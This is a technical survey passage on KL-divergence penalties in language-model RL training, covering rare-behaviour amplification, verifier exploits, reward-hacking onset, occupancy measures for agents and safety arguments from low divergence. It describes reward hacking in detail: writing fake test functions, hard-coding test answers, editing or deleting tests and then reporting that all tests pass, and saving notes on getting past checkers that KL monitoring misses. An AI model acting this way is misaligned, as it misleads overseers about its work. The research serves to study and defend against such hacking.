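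A second experiment used a real weakness in a reward model instead of an artificial tail. The researchers trained a policy to write token sequences, often nonsense, that an 8-billion-parameter reward model would overrate, and the results followed the same pattern. All runs in both experiments used a penalty coefficient of 1. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty, and a KL run with a higher coefficient would have been a useful control. Computing a Rényi divergence alongside the usual KL on saved responses takes almost no extra compute, but the Rényi estimate is even more sensitive to rare responses that a sample misses.

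### Close to the imitation, far from the people

The reference policy is a language model trained to imitate text that people wrote. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a policy that stays close to the reference also stays close to how those people behave.

A policy can stay close to an imitator of people without staying close to the people themselves. If people never take some action, an imitator that takes it once in a thousand times but otherwise matches them is excellent by the usual standard, because the people's divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies this imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. Training an imitator minimises KL(people ‖ imitator), which penalises it only lightly for occasionally doing things that people never do.

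A policy trained with reinforcement learning can look for these mistakes and amplify them. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a limit on how much divergence that takes, for an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computable way of predicting actions, gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes people. Let E be an event that has never happened before. Once E occurs, there is a policy whose expected reward is as close to the maximum as you like and whose divergence from the imitator over the rest of its lifetime is at most

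$$\Delta\ln 2 \text{ nats}, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d$$

K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that does a given job. The jobs are computing the reward function U, recognising the event E, and computing the target reward v multiplied by ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d is small. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. That bound is also true but looser than the one in the proof.)

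The proof pairs every predictor in the mixture with a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens, then predicts whatever would earn nearly the maximum reward. The twin's program needs at most Δ extra bits, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Data from before E can't change their relative weights, because both made the same predictions. When E occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a policy can make that behaviour certain with a KL divergence of at most Δ ln 2 nats. If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give the behaviour about a one-in-a-million chance, and the divergence would be 13.9 nats.

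This bound doesn't depend on how the people being imitated behave. Even if they would never behave that way, the imitator hasn't seen them after E and can't rule it out. More training data helps only by including simple events that would otherwise be unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can imitate people perfectly until such an event occurs, using none of its KL budget, and then use all of it.

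Applying the result to real systems requires assuming also that near-maximal reward is dangerous and that trained networks resemble this ideal reasoner. Solomonoff induction can't be run on a computer, but Cohen and colleagues regard it as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction, and take its failure as a warning about increasingly capable predictors.

A different divergence wouldn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two models give any set of responses, is much worse. Raising a behaviour to 1% of responses produces a total variation distance of about 0.01, whether the behaviour started at one in a million or one in a trillion. The KL divergence is 0.082 nats in the first case and 0.22 in the second, and it is infinite if the behaviour was impossible under the reference. They prove that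 under a total variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximise expected reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

The argument also applies to Rényi penalties. The proof shows that the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the exploiting policy gives it. The ratio of the exploiting policy's probability to the imitator's therefore never exceeds 2^Δ, so the same limit of Δ ln 2 nats holds for Rényi divergences of every order.

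### The teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, before any instruction tuning. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and the policy wrote the teacher's, with Mixtral as its reference. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

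A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the policy found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so high that the policy learned nothing. The researchers instead built a network that can't exceed a set KL budget over the episode and that determines how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and dropped one of the four because it learned little.

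With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fits more empty replies into the episode. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After several silent exchanges, Mixtral, the reference policy, predicts more silence, so continuing adds very little divergence. With 10 nats, the policy did the same thing less reliably, and the budget was too small for it to change the spacing as well.

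GPT-3.5 compared transcripts in pairs, and the table gives the share of comparisons that the more heavily optimised policy won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The reward was deliberately crude, so maximising it predictably made the teacher worse, but the important result is how little divergence this took. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy diverges by more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text, but by at most 10 nats from the model that imitates them. They didn't directly measure the divergence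 from the human writers.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows a policy steering an imitator into a simple behaviour with little KL divergence. In the theorem, the behaviour is simple because a short program can describe it as maximising the reward. Silence, the behaviour in the experiment, is simple regardless of the reward, and it happened to score well.

### Why the total matters for safety

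Cohen and colleagues then retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20, whereas the teacher should have become more normal if the per-token figure measured how far behaviour can change. Switching to silence uses up divergence only once, and a longer episode leaves more time to benefit from the switch. They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

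The lower bound leads to the same advice, as a limit of 0.02 nats per token shows:

| Response length (tokens) | Total allowed (nats) | Rarest reference behaviour that the policy could always show |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | One in 7 |
| 1,000 | 20 | One in 485 million |
| 10,000 | 200 | One in 10⁸⁷ |

For a model that reasons over thousands of tokens, a per-token limit of this size rules out almost no behavior. Longer answers can raise the total divergence harmlessly, so the per-token figure still helps explain a rise, but a team should use the total to judge what the policy could be doing.

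Even the total divergence for one response is a looser measure than the one in Theorem 1, where Cohen and colleagues sum the divergence over the agent's whole lifetime and take the worst case over everything it might observe. An ordinary chart restarts the sum with each response and averages over prompts. A policy that behaves normally until it sees one rare kind of message would therefore exceed a worst-case limit long before it changed the chart.

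### A reference that allows for its own ignorance

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with a pessimistic imitator, which comes from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the people it has observed, and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. If three models put the probability of action A at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.65, and of B at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.35, the imitator assigns 0.6 to A and 0.3 to B. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that it asks a person for help.

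If the set includes the true model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to actions that the people would never take, so no policy within a finite limit can take them. If the true model is among the initial candidates, the designer can choose a threshold for membership that keeps it in the set forever with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

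Such an imitator regularly interrupts to ask for help, though the probability of it asking goes to zero over time. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to build one at a practical scale. An ensemble of models could stand in for the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that where mistakes could be catastrophic, because every model might overlook the same possibility. They also accept that a system that stays close to human behaviour can't do everything a superhuman system could.

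Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that some loss of capability can be worthwhile. In their model, a very capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward for outcomes tends to do great harm. They prove that for some reward and some strength of KL penalty towards a harmless baseline, the agent does better than the baseline. The theorem doesn't give the number of nats of divergence this penalty allows, and its baseline, a set of policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment, is very different from a language model.

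The reward model can also be made pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), removing the KL penalty improved PPO's results when the reward model had been fine-tuned to be pessimistic, but made them much worse when it was an ordinary proxy. Pessimistic fine-tuning addresses errors in the reward but not the imitator's errors.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that already runs on existing models. It draws a response from one of several models at random and accepts it with a probability that depends on how the models' probabilities for it compare. A response to which only one model gives a high probability is usually rejected. After R rejections, the method gives no answer. If s of the models are safe, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the safe models' average chance of giving one, even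 if the other models are malicious and unidentified. With R = 10, a behaviour that the safe models show once in a million responses can appear at most once in 100,000, whereas a KL budget of 10 nats would allow it in 76% of responses. The method requires models that often give a response similar probabilities. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the method would rarely answer.

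## Automatic checkers and agents that act over many steps

Automatic checkers avoid one problem from the previous section, because a reward of 0 or 1 can't have a heavy tail. But a unit test gives the same reward to a program that solves the problem and to one that returns hard-coded outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls an accepted wrong answer a hack and points out that the training objective depends only on the probability of acceptance, so it doesn't distinguish hacks from correct answers. Whether hacks or correct answers become more common then depends on the reference policy, the KL penalty and the details of training.

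### The penalty preserves the mix of accepted answers

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from the optimum of the penalised objective, which reweights the reference's responses by exp(r/β). Assume that the checker accepts every correct answer. Let A be the set of accepted answers to a prompt, and H the exploits among them. Every answer in A has a reward of 1, so the optimal policy multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, which cancels from the exploits' share:

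$$\frac{\pi^*(H\mid x)}{\pi^*(A\mid x)} = \frac{e^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(H\mid x)/Z(x)}{e^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)/Z(x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(H\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}$$

For any β above zero, exploits therefore make up the same share of accepted answers as they do under the reference policy. Lowering β makes the policy produce accepted answers more often but doesn't change the relative frequencies of those answers.

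Suppose the reference policy passes the checker on 20% of its attempts at a prompt, and a quarter of those passes are exploits. With β = 0.25, the factor exp(1/β) is about 55, and the optimal policy passes 93% of the time. The table compares it with other policies that have the same pass rate.

| Policy | Honest passes | Exploits | Failures | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 15% | 5% | 80% | 0 |
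| Penalised optimum | 70% | 23% | 7% | 1.27 |
| All passes honest | 93% | 0% | 7% | 1.53 |
| Most passes by exploit | 36% | 57% | 7% | 1.53 |
| All passes by exploit | 0% | 93% | 7% | 2.56 |

The optimal policy exploits the checker in 23% of its responses, up from 5%, and has the lowest divergence of any policy with its pass rate. A policy with the same pass rate that never exploited the checker would have a higher divergence. By the chain rule, the divergence is 1.27 nats for passing more often, plus the pass rate times the divergence of the new mix of accepted answers from the old one. The second term is zero only if the mix stays the same, and it increases whether exploits become a larger or smaller share of the mix. A divergence of 1.53 nats is therefore consistent with a policy that never exploits the checker and with one that exploits it in most of its responses.

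The penalty also discourages the policy from dropping the dishonest responses in the mix. At β = 0.25, the completely honest policy scores 0.067 lower on the penalised objective than the optimum, because its KL divergence is 0.27 nats higher and it earns no more reward. Training therefore needs a signal other than the checker to favour the honest policy. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that earlier work added a learned reward model, or a language model that judges whether a response does what the user intended. Both require running another model during training.

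The result holds for each prompt separately, but the exploit share of passes over all prompts together can still change. Take an easy prompt that the reference passes 80% of the time, with 5% of its passes by exploit, and a hard one that it passes 2% of the time, with half of its passes by exploit. Over both prompts, exploits make up 6% of the reference's passes. At the optimum for β = 0.25 they make up 21%, because the hard prompt supplies a much larger part of the passes. In Li and colleagues' setup, this effect alone adds 5.7 percentage points to the exploit share. A team that tracks exploits should therefore compute their share of passes for each prompt and then average. Otherwise it may mistake this shift for a change in how the policy solves any given problem.

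### How training departs from the optimum

Real training takes gradient steps on parameters that all prompts share, often without any KL penalty. Li and colleagues studied the consequences in a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with the 100 two-digit strings as possible answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong string. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the checker's rate of false acceptance constant. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the correct answer 44% of the time, and about 13% of accepted answers were exploits.

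| Training method | Change in exploit share, each wrong string accepted on one problem | Change, same wrong string accepted on all |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10 points | +3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −10 points | +60 points |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −10 points | +66 points |
| Plain gradient descent | −8 points | +87 points |

The penalised optimum would give zero in every cell, but training nearly eliminated the exploits that worked on only one problem and usually amplified the one that worked on every problem. With plain gradient descent, every accepted answer used the universal exploit by the end of training, and true accuracy was zero. The +3 in the first row is an average of ten runs whose final exploit shares ranged from 2% to 56%.

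A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every problem, the checker accepts it on a fraction u of them, and the model's overall pass rate is V. Training compares each reward with the average. When the checker accepts the answer, the reward is 1 − V above average, and when it rejects the answer, the reward is V below. Because the problems share parameters, these pushes add up to

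$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

The wrong answer becomes more common if the checker accepts it on a larger fraction of problems than the model currently passes. The model's pass rate, V, rises during training, so the same exploit can grow at first and shrink later. A fuller version of this comparison weights each problem by how often the model gives the wrong answer there and how strongly an update on one problem affects another. Even the fuller version covers only one of several effects of similar size, so it can indicate whether the wrong answer will probably become more or less common, but it can't predict the final share.

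Li and colleagues tested the explanation by giving each problem its own copy of the network. With separate copies, the final exploit share no longer depended on how many problems shared the same wrong string. When the same string worked on every problem, the separate copies reduced the exploit share by 9 points and reached 96% accuracy.

Adding a KL penalty moved training back towards the mix inherited from the reference policy, as the proposition predicts, which did harm where training had been removing exploits. For exploits that worked on only one problem, training at the lower β had reduced the exploit share by 10 points. Raising β to 0.3 left the share unchanged and lowered true accuracy from 98% to 82%. The penalty can help only when the reference's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

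In another experiment, the model had learned one universal wrong string and a different one for each problem. The researchers compared two repairs to the checker that removed equal numbers of accepted errors. Removing the universal string gave 99% true accuracy, while removing all the individual ones gave 91%. At the next higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The checker's reward stayed above 97% throughout, so a team could not have seen from the reward curve that it had made the less useful repair.

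It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models. The exploits were single strings that the researchers had planted through supervised training, while real exploits are usually strategies that can be worded in many ways. Li and colleagues think their result might reconcile earlier studies that disagree, and they cite two from 2026. In Chuyifei Zhang's comparison of leaky and repaired test suites, the leaks differed from task to task, and the wrong programs that trained models wrote seemed to be ones the base model already wrote. In work by Khalifa and colleagues, reinforcement learning amplified a hack that edits the test file and so works on every task. Nobody has yet measured how widely the exploits in either study apply, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

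### The starting exploit rate does not set the onset

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested whether counting exploits in the starting model's responses can predict reward hacking, using programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the checker. Their data include more than 19 million responses from 325 GRPO runs, which covered 33 combinations of settings on Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

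Each training environment contained one of two loopholes. In one, the prompt named a function, `run_tests()`, that would evaluate the solution but didn't show its code, so the model could write its own version that always passed. In the other, the prompt included the example tests, so the model could hard-code their answers. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled plus 3 for passing either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check, so successful exploits and real solutions received the same reward.

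A higher starting rate of exploits didn't always lead to an earlier onset. Some policies that rarely exploited the checker at first discovered the loophole and amplified it quickly, while others with higher starting rates took much longer. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different steps when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of responses per problem. Even runs with identical settings differed because of random sampling. None of these settings appears in the formula for the penalised optimum, so the formula can't predict the timing. (The runs did have a small KL penalty, usually with β = 0.001.)

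Sampling more responses per problem could make exploitation start earlier, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit that training can then reinforce. Exploitation also started earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that when hard problems come last, the model produces few correct answers late in training to compete with the exploit.

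The rate at which the reference policy exploits the checker determines the minimum KL divergence needed for exploits to become common. By the single-behaviour bound, exploits can reach 50% of responses only after the KL divergence reaches at least 0.51 nats if the reference rate is 10%, 1.6 nats if it is 1%, and 3.9 nats if it is 0.01%. A team can use the bound to estimate whether its alarm could go off before exploits reach that level, but not to predict how many training steps that will take.

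Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the timing. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. At each step it samples outcomes, then updates the probabilities for all problems using effects learned from real runs. They fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under one set of settings, then used it to predict the 4-billion-parameter model's onset under eight sets of settings. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85.

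Both methods had an error of exactly zero in one of the eight settings, probably because no run reached onset before training ended. In such cases, the researchers recorded the final step as the onset. Without that setting, the simulator is still clearly better, with an error of 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method.

The researchers then used the simulator to choose four problem orders. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and accuracy before onset was slightly higher. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less compute than three runs of the large model. The method needs labels for known exploits and a large model that trains on the same pool of problems, so it can't warn about a loophole that the team hasn't noticed.

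### Small changes in action, large changes in state

So far, each response has been a single action followed by a reward. An agent may run a command, read the output, edit a file and run another command, and each action affects what it faces next. The KL divergence between its actions and the reference policy's may stay small at every step even as the agent ends up in situations that the reference would rarely reach.

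The standard way to describe where a policy ends up is its occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that it visits. For a state s and an action a,

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t\ge 0}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,P_t(s,a)$$

Here P_t(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to one. A policy's expected reward is the average reward over this distribution.

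*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates the difference with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy chooses insulin doses. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at a typical step, so their dose distributions look similar. But the small reductions accumulate, and the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

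They also prove that a penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can't guarantee safety in general. For any such penalty, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective while lowering the true reward. In their construction, the reference policy has a small probability of leaving a good state at each step, and the new policy doubles it. If that probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the KL divergence is only 0.0004 nats per step, but the chance of leaving within 1,000 steps rises from 63% to 86%.

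As with long responses, the total KL divergence over an episode is a better guide than the average per step. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The environment's part is the same for the trained and reference policies, so it cancels in the ratio. The KL divergence between whole episodes is therefore the sum of the action divergences at each step, and the divergence between the distributions of states that the two policies reach can't exceed that sum.

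### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They call the proxy r-correlated if that correlation is r, where r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. In their traffic simulator example, average vehicle speed is a proxy for short journeys. The proxy works for ordinary driving, but the trained policy has its cars block the highway on-ramps, which speeds up the highway and leaves everyone on the ramps waiting.

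Under this definition, the policy in the earlier checker example would not be reward hacking even though its exploits more than quadrupled, because its honest passes also rose, from 15% to 70%.

Write G_true for a policy's gain in expected true reward over the reference and G_proxy for its gain in expected proxy reward. Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. The main theorem states that

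$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}\right] - 1$$

The proof standardizes both rewards and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference. Changing the distribution shifts any quantity's mean by at most its standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which limits how much of the proxy's gain can be false.

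For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1. The false part of the gain is then at most 0.6 standard deviations. If the proxy has risen by 0.8 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the proxy has risen by less than 0.6, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. In some environments, no policy can make the bound positive. Calculating the bound also requires an estimate of r, which depends on the unknown true reward.

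The Rényi divergence of order 2 from the previous section equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. Both respond far more than KL divergence to behaviour that is rare under the reference. In the earlier example, where a phrase rises from one response in a million to half of all responses, the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000, while the KL divergence is only 6.2 nats.

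### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, in RLHF, and in a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. For RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using each penalty's best coefficient. Higher scores are better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

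| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
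| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |

Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy mattered most in glucose control. Penalties on actions prevented the disastrous results of training without a penalty, but the resulting policies were no better than the reference. Penalties on occupancy brought the score close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. Replacing KL with chi-squared usually made a smaller difference, though the difference was large in the grid world.

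The RLHF column has no separate occupancy results because each episode is one response to one prompt. If the whole response counts as a single action, the two kinds of divergence are equal. Training with either the KL or the chi-squared penalty improved on the reference policy's 16.37, while training without a penalty fell to 9.16. Chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so this is weak evidence that chi-squared gives better models. The chi-squared runs did vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and tolerated a wider range of coefficients. The wider range is useful because the researchers chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which a team in practice couldn't do.

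An occupancy penalty is also harder to compute. Nobody can list how often a policy visits every state in a complicated simulator, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference's. If perfectly trained, this network outputs the logarithm of the ratio of the two occupancies.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this network received too few updates to estimate the ratios well, and that the traffic policy still visited states the reference never reached. Training the network more thoroughly roughly halved the time the policy spent in those states.

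Their own method considers every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and maximises the policy's result under the worst of them. With the proxy on the standard scale and its average under the policy written as m, the guaranteed gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is

$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - m^2}$$

In the example above, with r = 0.8, m = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, this guarantees a gain of 0.28, compared with 0.25 from the earlier theorem.

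The extra caution can lower the true reward. In RLHF, Liu and colleagues measured a worst-case reward of −0.10 for their method and −1.84 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method, on a scale where the reference policy scores zero. But on the reward model that stood in for the true reward, Liu and colleagues' policy scored 5.38 and the older method's policy scored 8.30. The new method also scored lower on true reward in traffic, but higher in the pandemic simulation. Its better worst case is partly by design, because the method maximises worst-case reward, and the calculation leaves out states the reference never visits. A team would have to decide how much expected quality to give up for protection against rewards that are possible but may be implausible.

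### Which tokens to count for an agent

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between actions and occupancy to matter for language models once developers train them over many turns or with tools. Their RLHF experiment covers neither case, but we can work out from the definitions how to measure such an agent's divergence.

An agent's transcript contains both tokens sampled from the policy and tokens from other sources. The divergence should count everything the policy sampled: its reasoning, its messages, the commands and arguments it sends to tools, and the markers that end each turn. It should exclude user messages, command output, web pages and error messages, because the environment's contribution to the episode's probability is the same under the policy and the reference model and therefore cancels. These excluded tokens must still be in the context when later tokens are scored,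 because the policy saw them when it chose its next action. A saved transcript can be scored under the reference model without rerunning the tools.

Failing to mask out tool output can ruin the measurement. Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens, with an average divergence of 0.02 nats each, and reads 20,000 tokens of web pages returned by a tool. The correct total is 10 nats. If training has made the model worse at predicting web pages by 0.001 nats per token, including them subtracts 20 nats, giving −10. Leaving the tool output out of the sum but counting its tokens in the average is also a mistake, because it lowers the per-token figure from 0.02 to about 0.0005.

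In long tasks, an agent may summarise its own history to save space. The summary's tokens count as actions when the agent writes them and as context afterwards. The reference should then get the same shortened context as the policy. If the policy hands part of the work to copies of itself, the KL total should include their tokens too. An episode that ends early, perhaps because the agent gave up or ran out of time, adds up KL over fewer tokens, so the KL chart should also show the number of steps.

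### What the token count leaves out

A correct KL total measures how unusual the agent's choices were under the reference, not their effects. The commands to delete a temporary folder and to delete the project's test folder can differ by only a few tokens. If the reference would delete a failing test in 1% of cases and the policy always does, that choice adds 4.6 nats, which is less than 0.0005 nats per token when averaged over 10,000 tokens. The agent's later report that all tests pass may add nothing, because the reference would probably write the same report once the failing test was gone.

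KL divergence can miss effects that last beyond an episode. Suppose an agent saves notes that it reads at the start of later tasks, and one note explains how to get past the checker. Writing the note adds to the divergence once. In later episodes the note is part of the prompt, and the reference policy, given the same note, may be just as likely to follow it. Divergence could then be close to zero in those episodes even though the agent exploits the checker in all of them. To detect this, the team can run the reference policy on the same tasks without the saved notes and compare its behavior with the agent's.

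If the state is the complete transcript so far, the ratio of occupancies can be computed directly from the token probabilities, without a second network. But that definition treats two transcripts as different states even if they leave the computer in the same condition. For monitoring, it is often more useful to compare the results of actions, such as which files the agent changed, whether it edited any tests, which services it contacted and how much money it spent. The team can run the reference agent on a few hundred of the same tasks, record these results for both agents, and compare how often each occurs. If the policy edits test files in 12% of tasks and the reference does so in 1%, the difference is obvious from the rates but adds only about 0.19 nats to the divergence.

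## Judging a low divergence as evidence of safety

KL divergence limits how often a policy can do things that its reference rarely does, so a low divergence from a reference that passed its safety tests is some evidence that the policy is safe. Someone who has to approve a model for release may be told that the policy is about as safe as the reference because the reference passed its tests and training moved the policy only 3 nats away from it. That argument omits the figures needed to work out how strict the limit is.

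### What the argument needs

Low divergence is evidence of safety only if the reference policy is acceptable in the setting where people will use the new model. At best, it shows that the new model is about as safe as the reference, and a base model is not very safe. A change of setting can also make old test results irrelevant. A chat model that sometimes recommends deleting the wrong folder is a nuisance, but with permission to run commands it can delete the folder itself. A policy with zero divergence from that model would be just as dangerous. Reviewers therefore need test results for the reference with the same tools, permissions and standing instructions as the released model.

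The developer should also name a bad behaviour, estimate how often the reference policy shows it, and state the highest acceptable rate. The single-behaviour bound gives the largest total divergence that guarantees the trained policy will not exceed that rate.

| Rate under the reference | Highest acceptable rate | Largest divergence that guarantees it (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 50% | 6.2 |
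| One in a million | 1% | 0.082 |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.00036 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.014 |

A divergence of 3 nats, as in the opening example, would allow a one-in-a-million behaviour to appear in up to 26% of responses. To guarantee that the behaviour appears in fewer than one in 10,000, the divergence would have to be over two thousand times smaller than what an ordinary mismatch between inference engine and trainer can add to a long response. A training run that changes a model enough to be useful will almost never stay that close to the reference policy. In practice, a low divergence can show that a rare behaviour hasn't taken over most responses, but not that it is still too rare to do serious harm.

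The reference's rate is uncertain too. If n responses contain no instance of a behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so 3,000 clean responses from the reference show only that the rate is below 0.1%. With a divergence of 1 nat, the policy could then show the behaviour in 22% of its responses. But 3,000 clean responses from the trained policy would show that its rate is below 0.1%, without any argument about divergence. When testers can recognise a behaviour, testing the final model nearly always gives better evidence.

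The limits in the table apply to a whole response, or a whole task for an agent, on the prompts where the behaviour could occur. As in the earlier example of medical advice, an average over all prompts can hide a large divergence on one kind of request, and would be no guide for a customer who sends mostly that kind. A developer should therefore report the divergence for each category of use, including attempted misuse and long conversations.

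Finally, the divergence estimate should come from fresh responses by the released policy, under the sampling settings that users will get. Even then, a sample can miss rare responses that account for most of the divergence. If it does, the estimate and its standard error will both be too small, since they come from the same sample, and a confidence interval around the estimate won't give a true upper bound.

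Software errors are another risk. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in the TRL library's code for correcting GRPO's KL penalty. Bajaj says the correction needed a separate probability ratio for each token, but one setting used the average ratio over the whole response. A contributor noticed this when comparing the code with a published specification. But the title Bajaj gives for the fix describes the opposite change, so it isn't clear which version was wrong. Bajaj writes that loss, reward and benchmark scores looked normal during affected runs, but doesn't show any such runs. The bug was in the gradient of the penalty, so the logged divergence may have been correct. The bug is still a good reason to have someone recompute the divergence with independent code before a safety claim depends on it.

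### The case for relying on closeness

The best argument for using divergence is its generality. The KL bound applies to every behaviour at once, including those nobody thought to test for, so it gives a guarantee that no finite set of tests can. If the total divergence on some class of prompts is 3 nats, for example, then nothing the reference does there once in a million responses can have become the policy's normal behaviour.

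There is also evidence that keeping a policy close to its reference prevents a good deal of exploitation. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward model that passes each response through a narrow internal representation, trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), compared policies trained against this reward model with policies trained against an ordinary one. It used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was the judge.

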